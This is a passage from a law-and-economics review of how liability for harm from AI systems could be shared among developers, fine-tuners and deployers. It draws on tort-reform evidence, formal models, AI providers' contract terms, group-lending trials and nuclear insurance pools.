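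Several checks support the result. Death rates did not fall significantly in the two years before a reform, which they might have done if reforming states were already becoming safer. Deaths outside hospitals fell by 4.4%, so better hospital treatment of accident victims probably doesn't explain the change. The reforms had no detectable effect on overdoses or car accidents. The overdose estimate is too imprecise to help much, since it is compatible with a fall or a rise of more than 10%. The car accident estimate is precise enough to rule out a fall of 2.8%, but car accidents also lead to many lawsuits, so the lack of an effect there is a little puzzling.

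The study's main weakness is that it measured deaths but not how much care the parties took. It did not observe whether rich defendants brought more judgment-proof parties into court, or whether those parties then took more precautions. It also left out the cost of the additional litigation.

*Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) did not find the same effect in data from 1981 to 2000. In its main estimate, reform of joint and several liability was associated with a statistically insignificant 2.1% rise in non-traffic accidental deaths. Carvell and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to Rubin and Shepherd's decisions to count overdoses and not to allow for separate state trends. When Rubin and Shepherd did allow for state trends, they estimated a 1.4% fall, which was also not significant. The two studies are therefore compatible with a small reduction in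 deaths, but the result depends heavily on how researchers model the trends.

Rubin and Shepherd also suggest ways lower liability could reduce deaths without making firms more careful. Safety equipment and medicines might become cheaper, more doctors might practise in the state, and potential victims might take more care if they expected less compensation. The finding about deaths outside hospitals is evidence against the explanation about doctors, but not against the others.

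Both studies found more deaths after a different reform, which let defendants subtract a victim's insurance payouts from the damages. Carvell and colleagues estimate the increase at about 4.4%. That reform reduces the total defendants pay, whereas reform of joint and several liability mainly changes who pays. This fits the view that reducing the total makes potential defendants less careful, while dividing the same total differently may not.

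Medical research gives some support to the idea that a new division of liability can help. Currie and MacLeod studied US births from 1989 to 2001 and found fewer caesarean sections and fewer complications of labour and delivery after reform of joint and several liability. They reason that hospitals had been the rich defendants, so the reform made doctors responsible for more of the damages. A study by Iizuka, summarised in the review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, found fewer preventable complications after the same reform. But in *State medical malpractice laws and utilization of surgical treatment*, older patients with a torn shoulder tendon were five percentage points more likely to have surgery in states that had reformed. That study compared states during a single period, so other differences between them may explain the result, and more surgery isn't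 necessarily worse care.

### A rich developer and a small fine-tuner

In the three-firm example, suppose the fine-tuner has no assets and makes no effort, while the other two firms are rich. Under several liability, the developer and the deployer each still owe a third of the loss and choose an effort of 4/3, so the expected loss is 89.3. Under joint and several liability, each owes half and chooses an effort of 2. The expected loss is then 84, the same as when all three firms can pay. If the developer is the only firm that can pay, the expected loss is 94.7 under several liability and still 84 under joint and several liability.

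The domino effect can reverse this ranking if the patients can collect from only one firm and that firm has moderate assets. Suppose the fine-tuner is bankrupt and the developer is abroad, where the patients cannot collect. Under joint and several liability, the deployer owes the full yearly loss. If it takes care, its lowest total cost is 92, at an effort of 4. If its assets are below 92, it does better to make no effort and lose what it has. Under several liability, its best effort costs it 32.4 in total, including its share of the loss, so it makes some effort if its assets exceed 32.4.

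A company at a landfill can offset some of another's damage by dumping less, but if a fine-tuner removes a safeguard from an AI system, more effort by the developer may not protect patients at all. Joint and several liability then helps only if the developer can also make the fine-tuner more careful, for instance by refusing access to firms that skip tests.

The American reforms are an even weaker guide to no-fault sharing, because they let defendants dispute their shares of responsibility and Carvell and colleagues' theory depends on those disputes. If a scheme fixed equal shares, the developer would owe a third even if it proved the fine-tuner careless, so it would have no reason to bring the fine-tuner into court. A no-fault scheme with fixed several shares would therefore leave the fine-tuner's share unpaid without putting any new pressure on the fine-tuner.

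### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and adapt the model. The developer may have no contract with these users and may not know who they are. Joint and several liability would make the developer responsible for their shares of the damages whenever they couldn't pay or victims couldn't find them.

Shavell notes that extending liability to a richer party reduces risk to the extent that this party can control the one causing the harm. For buildings, *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* similarly favours joint and several liability when one party can supervise the others, as a main contractor can supervise subcontractors, and liability in proportion to responsibility when the parties act independently. By this test, joint and several liability is better suited to a developer that controls access to its model than to one that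 has published the weights.

Before publication, an open-weight developer can still test the model, leave dangerous material out of the training data or decide not to publish. Joint and several liability would give it more reason to do each of these, but it could also deter useful releases. Suppose 1,000 firms would each gain 5 from a free model and each cause an expected loss of 2 to other people. Publication would produce a net gain of 3,000, but a developer that earned nothing from the model and might have to cover the full 2,000 would keep it private.

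Several liability would limit what the developer owes, but victims would often not recover the rest of their losses. Carvell and colleagues' mechanism would not help them much, because the developer can't bring an unknown user into court. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* distinguishes injurers who can't be found from those who can't pay. A rich user whom victims can identify one time in ten expects to pay only a tenth of any harm it causes, whereas a poor user whom they can always identify pays in full for small harms but only in part for large ones.

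The comparison with building contractors is also imperfect. A contractor can inspect the site and dismiss a subcontractor, but it usually makes no decision as consequential as publishing a model that nobody can recall. The developer's choices may matter more than any other firm's, even if it has no control over users.

### A loss larger than any firm's assets

Some harms may be too large for any one firm to pay for, but not for the whole chain. Jacob and Lovat model a technology supplier and an industrial operator in this position. If the harm is 100, and the operator has 80 and the supplier has 50, then the operator must pay at least 50 and the supplier at least 20 for victims to be fully compensated. The law can change only how the remaining 30 is divided. However it is divided, the operator takes too little care because it never bears the full loss. The supplier also takes too little care,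 unless it has no competitors and can charge the operator for the full value of a safer product.

A catastrophe could cost more than the firms' combined assets. Suppose an accident would cost $1 trillion, and the developer has $100 billion, the deployer $20 billion and the fine-tuner $10 million. An equal share would be $333 billion, so each firm would lose everything under either several or joint and several liability. Free riding would no longer weaken incentives, because no firm would pay less when another paid more. But together the firms would have only about 12% of the loss at stake. Charging every firm the full loss would not help, since none can pay more than it has.

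A precaution that halved a 1% yearly chance of this accident would be worth $5 billion a year to society. It would save the developer only $0.5 billion a year under strict liability. Under negligence with perfect proof it would save the developer $1 billion, still only a fifth of its value to society.

Shavell's nuclear utility is the closest comparison, but it may overstate how well liability would work for AI companies. Much of an AI company's value depends on investors' expectations, which could collapse after a catastrophe before any court awarded damages. If the owners would lose that value anyway, the threat of liability gives them little extra reason to prevent a catastrophe. Courts might also be unable to handle the claims.

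Of the remedies Shavell discusses, direct safety regulation depends least on a firm's assets, provided the regulator knows which precautions to require. But it doesn't make a firm count the remaining risk when deciding whether to build a dangerous system. Compulsory insurance can do so through its premiums, though an insured firm may take less care if the insurer can't observe what it does. Criminal penalties can deter people who have little money to lose, but they are costly to impose.

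A legislature could also ban firms without enough assets from the activity, but this may exclude firms that ought to take part. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has an expected loss of about $100,000. Requiring owners to hold $2 million in assets would exclude some who could pay the expected loss and might have run the plant with adequate care.

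## How prices and contracts move liability along the chain

Firms in an AI supply chain buy from and sell to one another, so if a new law makes the developer pay part of a patient's loss, the developer can raise its price. This is the basis of an objection, associated with the economist Ronald Coase, that if firms can bargain cheaply over everything that matters, the legal split of liability changes what they pay one another but not how much safety work they do.

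In the three-firm example, suppose the deployer alone is strictly liable. Without a safety contract, it makes an effort of 4, the other two firms make none, and the expected loss is 84. The deployer could instead pay the developer and the fine-tuner to make an effort of 4 each. Their work would cost 16 and reduce the deployer's expected liability by 32, leaving a gain of 16 to share. If the law split the loss equally, a contract for the same efforts would save the three firms 10.7 in total. Under either rule, the firms have a reason to agree on an effort of 4 each, which would reduce the expected loss to 52.

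If this is right, replacing single-firm liability with shared liability would not change safety effort. The argument depends on what the firms can put in a contract.

### Liability in the price of access

Tsoy's model has one developer that sells access to an AI model to several firms. The developer first decides how much safety data to collect. It then negotiates a fee with each firm, and the firms collect more safety data and compete for sales. In the basic version, only these firms pay for accidents. The developer still gains from safety, because the firms will pay more for a safer AI model.

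In an appendix, Tsoy makes the developer liable too, assuming that customers pay by usage. If the law only moves part of an existing liability from a customer to the developer, the access fee rises, but safety investment and every firm's profit stay the same. For example, if a customer expects accidents to cost it $10,000 a year and the law moves $4,000 of that cost to the developer, the customer's fees rise by $4,000.

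When firms become liable for losses that victims used to bear, preventing accidents becomes more valuable to them. But the product also becomes less profitable, so they sell less and have less to gain from improving it. Which effect is larger depends on how many of the accidents could be prevented with more safety data.

Suppose the highest price anyone would pay for the product is 1, unavoidable costs are 0.50, and preventable accidents cost 0.02 per sale before the firms collect extra data. In Tsoy's formulas, the incentive to collect data depends on the margin left after unavoidable costs multiplied by the cost of preventable accidents, here 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.0100. If new liability adds 0.01 for preventable accidents and 0.01 for unavoidable ones, this figure rises to 0.49 × 0.03 = 0.0147. If accidents fall in inverse proportion to safety data, each customer then aims for 21% more data.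 If new liability instead adds 0.001 for preventable accidents and 0.05 for unavoidable ones, the figure falls to 0.45 × 0.021 = 0.00945 and each customer aims for 3% less data.

A no-fault rule that covers every loss applies to more unavoidable accidents than a rule that requires proof of a defect, so it is closer to the second case. Accidents would still fall in that case, because sales would drop by about 10%.

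Sellers pass some of the new cost on to buyers by raising prices. In Tsoy's market model, three competitors whose products are half interchangeable would pass on two thirds of a rise in their common costs, and ten such competitors would pass on 85%. These figures are theoretical and aren't based on observed AI prices.

In this model, splitting an existing liability has no effect on safety because the developer and each customer bargain over both the fee and the customer's safety data. If they could bargain only over the fee, a customer whose share of the loss fell from all of it to half would aim for 71% as much data as before, and preventable accidents per sale would rise by 41%.

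A developer that sells at a published price is closer to this second situation. Suppose it owes a third of the patient's $90,000 loss, and half of its pharmacy customers have a 10% yearly risk of such a stroke while the other half have reduced it to 5%. The developer expects to pay $3,000 a year for each riskier pharmacy and $1,500 for each safer one. If it charges them all $2,250 more, the increase works like a flat levy for this part of the loss, because a pharmacy that improves its safeguards gets no discount.

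The developer still invests too little, because the fee returns only part of the value of its data. Suppose customers pay by subscription, the developer captures half of the value it creates, and the usefulness of its data grows with the square root of the amount. The developer then collects about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profits. Customers that collect data themselves make up the difference at a higher cost.

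None of this applies to catastrophic risks, which Tsoy leaves out.

### A legal minimum that lets the developer stop

Laufer and colleagues study legal minimum levels of safety rather than liability. They find that a weak minimum for the firm that adapts a model can backfire. In a simple example, a developer brings an AI model to safety level x at a cost of x², and a specialist then adapts it, raising the level to y at a cost of (y − x)². The finished product earns revenue of y, which the two firms agree to split equally. The developer's profit is therefore y/2 − x², and the specialist's is y/2 − (y − x)².

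Without regulation, the specialist adds safety until the next unit costs as much as its half of the revenue from that unit. This happens when 2(y − x) = 1/2, so it adds 0.25 however much the developer has added. The developer makes the same calculation and also adds 0.25. The final safety level is 0.5, and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4. If the developer does nothing, the specialist has to add all 0.4 itself. It earns 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04, which is still better than abandoning the product. The developer receives 0.2 for no work, which is more than the 0.1875 it earns by investing, so it stops investing and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect.

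Strict liability would not cause this problem in the same game, because it rewards every additional unit of safety instead of requiring a particular level. If each unit also saved the specialist 0.2 in damages, the specialist would add 0.35, the developer would still add 0.25, and final safety would be 0.6.

Negligence is more like a legal minimum. If courts judged only the specialist, and only on whether its finished product had reached 0.4, and awarded large enough damages when it had not, the developer could again stop investing. The backfiring effect is therefore a reason for caution about a fault test that applies to one firm, but not an argument against strict shares.

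A contract about effort could also prevent the backfiring. With the minimum of 0.4, the two firms earn 0.24 in total. If each added 0.5, final safety would be 1 and they would earn 0.5 in total. But they cannot enforce such an agreement in this game, and once the developer has added 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25. Laufer and colleagues show that regulating both firms can replace the missing contract. A minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product would raise each firm's earnings from 0.1875 to 0.25.

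The timing of negotiations may help explain why Tsoy does not find the backfiring effect. In the game above, the firms agree on revenue shares before the developer starts work, so the developer's share does not fall if it leaves more work to the specialist. In Tsoy's model, the firms negotiate after the developer has invested, so the developer receives a lower fee if it leaves the customer more work.

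### When users cannot see the developer's work

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models a developer whose investment in accuracy nobody else can observe. A doctor asks an AI system whether to proceed with a risky treatment. The system either has reliable information or is hallucinating, in which case its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The doctor can pay to check the recommendation, which catches some hallucinations.

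If the doctor is liable for harm to the patient, he checks whenever it is worthwhile, but the developer invests nothing in accuracy because customers will not pay more for an improvement they cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the doctor has less reason to check. If everyone could see the system's accuracy, making the doctor liable would give both of them efficient incentives, much as in the Coasean objection. De Chiara and colleagues connect this to Hay and Spier (2005), who study products that injure third parties and find that making only users liable is efficient if users can pay damages and can see how much manufacturers invest in safety.

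The numbers behind one of their figures show how much the choice can matter. The treatment is harmful in 30% of cases, causing a loss of 20 each time. The doctor gains 4 from giving the treatment but loses 4 in reputation if it causes harm. Checking costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. The table applies the model to these numbers and shows the expected harm per patient. Baseline reliability is the chance that the system has reliable information before the developer invests further.

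| Baseline reliability | Nobody liable | Doctor liable | Equal shares | Developer liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| 70% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Equal shares reduce harm in every row compared with no liability. But when baseline reliability is 50% or 70%, they do worse than making either party solely liable. A doctor who owes only half of the loss no longer finds checking worthwhile, and a developer that owes half invests only half as much. A small change in the split can reverse this. If the doctor's share were 60% and baseline reliability were 50%, he would check again and expected harm would fall to 0.29.

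De Chiara and colleagues rank the rules by the two parties' combined profits, which also include the value of successful treatments. With these numbers, combined profits are higher with the doctor liable until baseline reliability reaches about 65%, and with the developer liable after that. A legislature that cared only about harm would keep the doctor liable until about 89%, when even a fully liable doctor stops checking.

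They also examine a rule that makes the doctor liable if he doesn't check and the developer liable if he does. This rule can preserve both incentives, but courts need proof that the doctor checked, and sometimes proof of what he found. It can also lead a doctor to make useless checks just to avoid liability.

### Liability that reaches the developer through lost sales

*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) studies a 2024 US federal rule that bars healthcare providers from using clinical algorithms in discriminatory ways. The paper's model assumes that doctors know how accurate an AI system is. A doctor is liable if the system is less accurate for a disadvantaged group of patients and its advice leads to the wrong treatment for one of them. The developer is not liable but earns a fee each time a doctor uses the system.

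As the doctor's liability rises, he uses the system less for the disadvantaged group, and the lost fees give the developer a reason to improve its accuracy for those patients. Under some conditions, their access to AI falls at first and then recovers. Once liability is high enough, the developer offers a system that is equally accurate for both groups, though it may be less accurate than before for the other patients. Liability on the deployer alone can therefore give the developer a reason to improve the system without a contract about safety, if the deployer can see the improvement and cut its purchases. The model leaves out malpractice, so it covers only part of a doctor's liability.

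A contract can also set the liability shares directly, but the firm that writes it may not choose the safest shares. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models a platform that decides what share of the cost of each diagnostic error its doctors must pay. A doctor can confirm the AI system's suggestion in 5 minutes, with a 10% error rate, or make an independent diagnosis in 10 minutes, with a 5% error rate. Each error costs $2,000, so the slower method saves an average of $100 per patient. Doctors consider the extra effort equivalent to a $60 cost, so they choose the slower method only if their share exceeds 60%.

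The platform sets the doctors' share of liability at 40%, and the doctors use the faster method. A higher share would reduce what the platform pays for errors, but it would also raise the cost of getting doctors to accept the liability and keeping them on staff. With 50 patients an hour, the slower method would prevent $5,000 of errors an hour, more than the additional doctors and waiting would cost. Xiao chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not to estimate how real platforms behave.

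### What AI providers' contracts say

In their standard terms, providers promise to cover some of a customer's losses, but mainly those from intellectual property claims. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic defends paying customers against claims that its services or their output infringe intellectual property, and pays any resulting judgment. Customers in turn indemnify Anthropic against claims about the data they supply or about uses that break its policies. Neither indemnity covers an ordinary claim by a patient who received bad advice.

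OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain a similar indemnity for intellectual property claims. By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Google, IBM, Adobe and others were also offering similar protection, though generally not to users of free versions, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*.

These indemnities can affect how careful firms are. OpenAI's indemnity does not apply if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features, or if the infringing output was modified or combined with other companies' products. Customers therefore have a reason to keep the filters on. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's promise to protect customers from copyright claims may also commit the company to investing more in preventing infringement. A similar clause could cover injuries, for example by protecting a pharmacy that had passed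 an agreed set of tests.

The standard terms leave the customer with most of the responsibility for harmful advice. Anthropic provides its services "as is" and does not promise that the output is accurate. Customers must decide whether the output suits their purpose and whether a human should review it. OpenAI states that its services are not intended to diagnose or treat any health condition, and it makes users responsible for what its AI agents do on their behalf.

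Anthropic's terms also cap each side's liability for damages connected with the contract at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap applies to negligence and strict product liability as far as the law allows, but not to the indemnities. The terms exclude liability for indirect losses.

Such a limit could partly override how the law divides a loss. Suppose the pharmacy chain buys access on these terms for $20,000 a year, and the law makes the three firms jointly and severally liable for the patient's $90,000 loss. The patient did not sign the contract, so she can normally still collect the full amount from any of them. If she collects from the pharmacy, it can recover $30,000 from the fine-tuner, but the contract could limit its recovery from the developer to $20,000, leaving the pharmacy to bear $40,000 instead of $30,000. If she collects from the developer, the same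 limit would cap what it recovers from the pharmacy and leave the developer with $40,000, unless the pharmacy had broken the usage policy and owed it an indemnity. The firms' final shares would therefore depend on which of them the patient sued.

The limit also weakens the developer's incentive to prevent harm. If it applies to the year's claims combined, the developer would owe the pharmacy nothing more for a second stroke that year, and so would have less reason to prevent one. A legislature that wanted to preserve the liability shares it set would have to restrict such clauses. But the developer could still raise its prices, and Anthropic's terms allow it to change its published rates with 30 days' notice.

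### Why bargaining may not protect patients

Even under a perfect contract, the firms will agree on the safety work that minimises their own total costs, which include harm to patients only if someone in the chain has to pay for it. In the three-firm example, if patients recover their whole loss, the best contract for the firms requires an effort of 4 from each and leaves an expected loss of 52. If patients recover only half, it requires an effort of 2 from each and leaves an expected loss of 76. If patients recover nothing, the firms have no reason to sign a safety contract.

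The chain's total liability can therefore affect safety work even when its division among the firms does not. If patients often go uncompensated because they cannot prove who was careless, a no-fault rule raises that total and gives the firms a reason to do more safety work, however well they bargain. If a single firm already pays for every loss, dividing its liability among several firms does not raise the total.

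A contract about effort also requires each firm to know whether the others kept their promises. If only one firm's work is hidden, the firms can still reach the best outcome if that firm indemnifies the others for the whole loss and the contract specifies the rest of the work. If two firms' work is hidden, Holmstrom's problem returns, because those two firms must divide the loss. The table shows the best the three firms can do if they can all pay and together owe exactly the patients' loss.

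| Firms whose work is hidden | Expected loss | Total cost, including effort |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 52 | 76 |
| Two | 68 | 80 |
| Three | 84 | 86.7 |

If customers know least about the developer's work, the contract should put most of the loss on the developer. Limits on the developer's liability instead shift loss away from it. If a small fine-tuner does the work that customers can't see, its indemnity for the whole loss may be worthless because it cannot pay.

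Developers of open-weight models have few ways to shift liability through prices or contracts. A developer that gives its model away has no access fee to raise, so it cannot pass its liability on to the firms that use the model. It also cannot easily bargain with thousands of unknown users over the tests they should run. Moving part of the loss to such a developer gives it more reason to take care and gives users less, and no change in price or contract offsets either effect. The legal split of liability is therefore likely to affect safety effort more for open-weight models than for models sold under contract.

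## When shared liability makes firms watch one another

Contracts about safety work fail when firms can't see what the others have done. Shared liability may help, because a firm that pays for its partners' failures has a reason to find out how careful they are. It can inspect their work, refuse to deal with careless firms and teach the others. If this effect is strong enough, firms that share a loss will do more safety work than the free-riding argument predicts.

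### A reason to inspect, exclude and teach

Under equal strict shares, the fine-tuner does not run its missing test if the test costs 3, because the test would save each of the three firms only 1.5 a year. But suppose the developer can check the fine-tuner's records for 0.5 a year and deny it access to the developer's model if it skips the test. If losing access would cost the fine-tuner 10, it runs the test, and the developer saves 1 a year after paying for the checks.

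If nobody were liable, the developer would save nothing by checking. If the fine-tuner alone were liable and could pay, it would run the test unprompted to save 4.5. Monitoring therefore adds most when the careless firm cannot pay damages. If the fine-tuner had no assets, the developer and the deployer would each owe 45 under joint and several liability, and the fine-tuner's test would save each of them 2.25.

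Teaching can work without a threat. For example, if the developer gave the fine-tuner ready-made tests that cut the cost of testing from 3 to 1, the fine-tuner would run them for its own saving of 1.5.

Inspection works only if the developer can tell whether the fine-tuner ran the test and can punish it if it didn't. The group must also be small, because in a chain of ten firms with equal shares, each would save only 0.45 from the test, so none would spend 0.5 on checking. Even in a chain of three, the developer and the deployer would each prefer the other to do the checking.

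Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, applies this reasoning to rival developers of the most advanced models. If one of them caused a catastrophe that it could not fully pay for, the others would have to cover the rest. Suppose five developers have $100 billion each, and one causes $300 billion of damage. It pays its entire $100 billion, and the other four pay $50 billion each. A precaution that halved a 1% yearly chance of this accident would be worth $1.5 billion a year to society. It would save the developer that took it $0.5 billion a year, the same as without the scheme. It would also save each rival $0.25 billion a year, or $1 billion for the four together, whereas without the scheme it would save them nothing.

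The developer's incentive stays the same only because it has to exhaust its assets before its rivals pay. If its rivals started paying once the damage passed $50 billion, its saving would fall to $0.25 billion. Friedman considers such lower thresholds because a failing company might be close to an important safety discovery or might sell its assets to a less scrupulous one. He also argues that if sharing made developers more reckless, their rivals would have more reason to restrain them. That helps only if the rivals can see the recklessness and have the power to stop it. His formula for dividing the bill might use computing power, model size and revenue, which measure a developer's size better than its carefulness.

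Holmstrom's conclusion can also fail when partners see one another's work. Strausz (1999), in *Efficiency in sequential partnerships*, considers partners who act in turn and learn something about what earlier partners did, though they cannot prove it to a court. He shows that a budget-balanced sharing rule can make efficient effort the only equilibrium, because an earlier partner that slacks loses money when later partners respond. AI firms also work in sequence, but a legislature would have to design the shares for this purpose. With fixed shares, as Varian found, a firm that moves first may leave the work to others.

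### Group charges in the laboratory

Water pollution from farms poses a problem similar to that of harm from an AI supply chain, because a regulator can measure the pollution in a river but not each farm's contribution. In 1988, the economist Kathleen Segerson proposed charging every polluter according to the total. In the standard version, each polluter pays for all the damage from pollution above a target, whoever released it. Alpízar (2004) notes that the charges then add up to more than the damage, as they would if every AI firm owed the whole loss.

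Suter and colleagues (2008) tested charges of this kind in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*. Emissions came close to the best level for society when participants could not communicate, but fell well below it when they could. This matches the earlier calculation that AI firms would spend too much on safety if each owed the full loss and they planned together.

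Dividing the charge by the number of polluters removes the excess, so together they pay exactly the damage from each extra unit above the target, as firms do under equal strict shares. But each polluter has too little reason to cut back alone, so this version depends on cooperation.

Sarr, Bchir and colleagues (2021), in *Is the "average Pigouvian tax" robust to the size of the group*, tested the divided charge on 160 students in Strasbourg. In each round, every student chose to invest between 0 and 20 tokens. Investing more earned the student more money, but if the group's total exceeded a target, all its members paid a charge on the excess. The students stayed in the same groups throughout and saw only the total the others had invested. They could talk every four rounds, but their agreements were not binding.

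In groups of four, each token above the target did damage of 52 and cost every member 13. A student who considered only personal earnings would invest 18 tokens, but 8 was best for the group. Other students played in groups of eight, some with a lower damage of 32 per token. The table shows their choices after they began talking. Its last column shows how much less a student would earn by choosing the group's best level rather than the selfish one when everyone else was selfish.

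| Group | Selfish choice | Best for the group | Average choice | Choices at the best level | Cost of cooperating alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four members | 18 | 8 | 8.6 | 79% | 22.5% |
| Eight members | 19 | 8 | 10.6 | 60% | 32.2% |
| Eight members, lower damage | 20 | 13 | 13.7 | 85% | 10.4% |

The groups of four closed 94% of the gap between the selfish choice and the best one, compared with 77% in the groups of eight. Sarr and colleagues suggest that people in larger groups are more afraid of being the only one to cooperate. The groups of eight with lower damage, where cooperating alone cost less, closed 90% of the gap. But the difference between the two kinds of eight-member group was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

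These results are encouraging for equal shares, since the students came close to the best outcome without seeing any individual's choice. But their task was easier than the one AI firms would face. The students chose effort as a single number and could all work out the right one, whereas AI firms would first have to agree on what counts as enough testing. The students also had identical earnings and costs, while a supply chain may combine a very large developer with a small fine-tuner. In other laboratory experiments, *Ambient-Based Pollution Mechanisms* found that differences in firm size affected how groups responded to such charges.

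Communication was also free, and Sarr and colleagues report that earlier work supported the divided charge only if communication was not too costly. It can be expensive for rival companies, because discussing limits on their activities may break antitrust law.

### Group loans in the Philippines

Lenders in poor countries have often made small borrowers guarantee one another's loans. Economists expected these guarantees to give borrowers a reason to keep bad risks out of the group, watch how the others used their money and press them to repay. But the guarantees could also lead a borrower who could repay her own loan to default if the group could not pay, because nobody in it would get another loan even if she repaid hers. This resembles the domino effect among firms that share liability.

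Giné and Karlan (2009), in *Group versus Individual Liability*, tested group guarantees with the Green Bank of Caraga, a Philippine bank that lent to women with small businesses. At the bank's 169 lending centres on the island of Leyte, groups of five women guaranteed one another's loans, and the rest of the centre backed each group's guarantee. Starting in August 2004, the bank removed the guarantees at randomly chosen centres but kept the weekly meetings where everyone made repayments. Because existing borrowers had joined under the guarantees, the researchers could separate the guarantees' effect on borrowers' behaviour from their effect on who joined.

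Over three years, existing borrowers did not default more often without the guarantees. The chance of any default 30 days after a loan fell due was 1.1 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval from 4.3 points lower to 2.2 points higher). Borrowers monitored one another's loans less, however. The guarantees had therefore increased monitoring, but the extra monitoring had no detectable effect on repayment.

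The exception was borrowers with weak social ties, who were more likely to have trouble repaying after the bank removed the guarantees. Reputation may have been enough to make well-connected women repay, while the others needed the pressure of a guarantee. If so, shared liability might have more effect among firms that have little other reason to care what their partners think.

In a second trial, Giné and Karlan randomly assigned 124 villages to group liability, individual liability or a change from group to individual liability after the first loan. Repayment did not differ significantly. But the bank opened centres in only 68 of the villages, and its officers were less willing to open them under individual liability. They may have avoided the riskiest villages, which would have hidden some effect on default.

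Shared liability can also drive participants away. J-PAL, a research organisation that summarises such trials, reports that existing centres were 13.7 percentage points less likely to close after switching to individual liability.

Default was rare in both trials, so monitoring could not have reduced it much. Everyone at a weekly meeting could also notice a missed payment, whereas a fine-tuner's partners might never learn about a skipped safety test.

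### The nuclear pool and Three Mile Island

American nuclear power resembles advanced AI more closely, with large companies, a dangerous technology and rare accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required plant operators to carry liability insurance. In 1975, Congress added a second layer, which makes all operators cover the losses when a major accident exceeds the first layer of insurance. They pay through retrospective premiums, which are due only after an accident.

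Each operator therefore has money at stake in every other operator's plants, but its stake may be small. If 50 operators shared the second layer equally, a precaution that prevented $100 million of expected loss in that layer would save each of them $2 million. An operator would be unlikely to pay for a thorough inspection of another company's plant to save $2 million, unless the operators shared the cost.

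Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that the pool did not at first lead operators to police one another. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) only after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. INPO inspects plants, collects the best working methods and gives operators report cards. It relies mainly on peer pressure but also has stronger sanctions. Operators must belong to INPO to buy insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer (one owned by its policyholders), which also uses INPO's inspections when setting premiums. INPO once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator.

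These arrangements meet the conditions for peer monitoring. Inspectors can see each plant's work, careless operators face sanctions, and one body monitors on behalf of all the operators. Trout judges from histories of the industry that the arrangements substantially improved safety at the worst plants and raised standards generally.

It is much less certain how much the shared liability contributed. The accident also led to public hostility and stricter regulation, which slowed the industry's growth and damaged its profits. Federal regulators can revoke a licence, and scholars whom Trout cites consider the threat of more regulation crucial to sustaining self-regulation. Operators also share a reputation, since an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them. They would have had this reason to police one another even without a pool.

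The pool existed for four years before the accident without producing anything like INPO, which is evidence against it being the main cause, although four years is a short time to build such an organisation. Trout argues that operators paid too little attention to a bill that might never come, and acted only after they had experienced a major accident and begun paying premiums in advance. The same history also fits the view that the accident and the regulation that followed were the main causes.

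A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer of its reactors, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly out of court. Firms that share liability might likewise prefer to keep a partner's failure quiet, especially if disclosing it would lead to more claims.

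### When insurance makes firms more careful

Firms that share a loss may also insure their shares, which can make them less careful or more careful. With an equal share of the loss and no insurance, the fine-tuner would run the test if it cost only 1. If the fine-tuner buys full insurance at a fixed premium, testing saves it nothing. If the insurer takes 1.5 off the premium for firms that test, the fine-tuner again has a reason to run the test.

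Insurance can do more when a firm cannot pay the damages it owes. If the fine-tuner had assets of only 10, testing would save it 0.5, which is less than the test costs, so it would skip the test. Compulsory insurance with a discount of 1.5 for testing would lead it to test. But the insurer must be able to see whether the fine-tuner tested, and the fine-tuner's partners face the same problem.

A single insurer covering all three firms could remove the free-riding problem, because the fine-tuner's test would reduce the insurer's expected payouts by the full 4.5. Even if the test cost 3, the insurer could offer a discount of 3.5 and still gain 1.

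Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, finds that insurers reduce harm most when they specialise, cover a few large clients and face losses so large that they can't wait for claims to learn about the risk. Mutual insurers have the best record, because their owners benefit directly from fewer accidents. Studies of pollution insurance found that cover for catastrophes such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks reduced harm, while cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes helped only a little or made firms less careful. In a study of American drivers, those who accepted monitoring in exchange for a possible discount became 30% safer.

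Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Trout cites research on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who hid damaging information, and on employment insurers that focused on teaching employers to avoid lawsuits. He expects strict or no-fault liability to make such tactics less useful, since a firm cannot avoid paying by hiding evidence of carelessness. Under negligence, a dominant insurer might even resist new safety methods, because courts could come to expect all its clients to adopt them.

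Good estimates of risk aren't enough to prevent accidents. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years, whereas a government report had estimated once in 20,000. In a country with 100 reactors, that would mean one such accident every four years rather than every 200. A 1992 study of past accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Yet the insurance pool that covered the industry's liability, and that still inspects plants and adjusts their premiums, did not prevent Three Mile Island.

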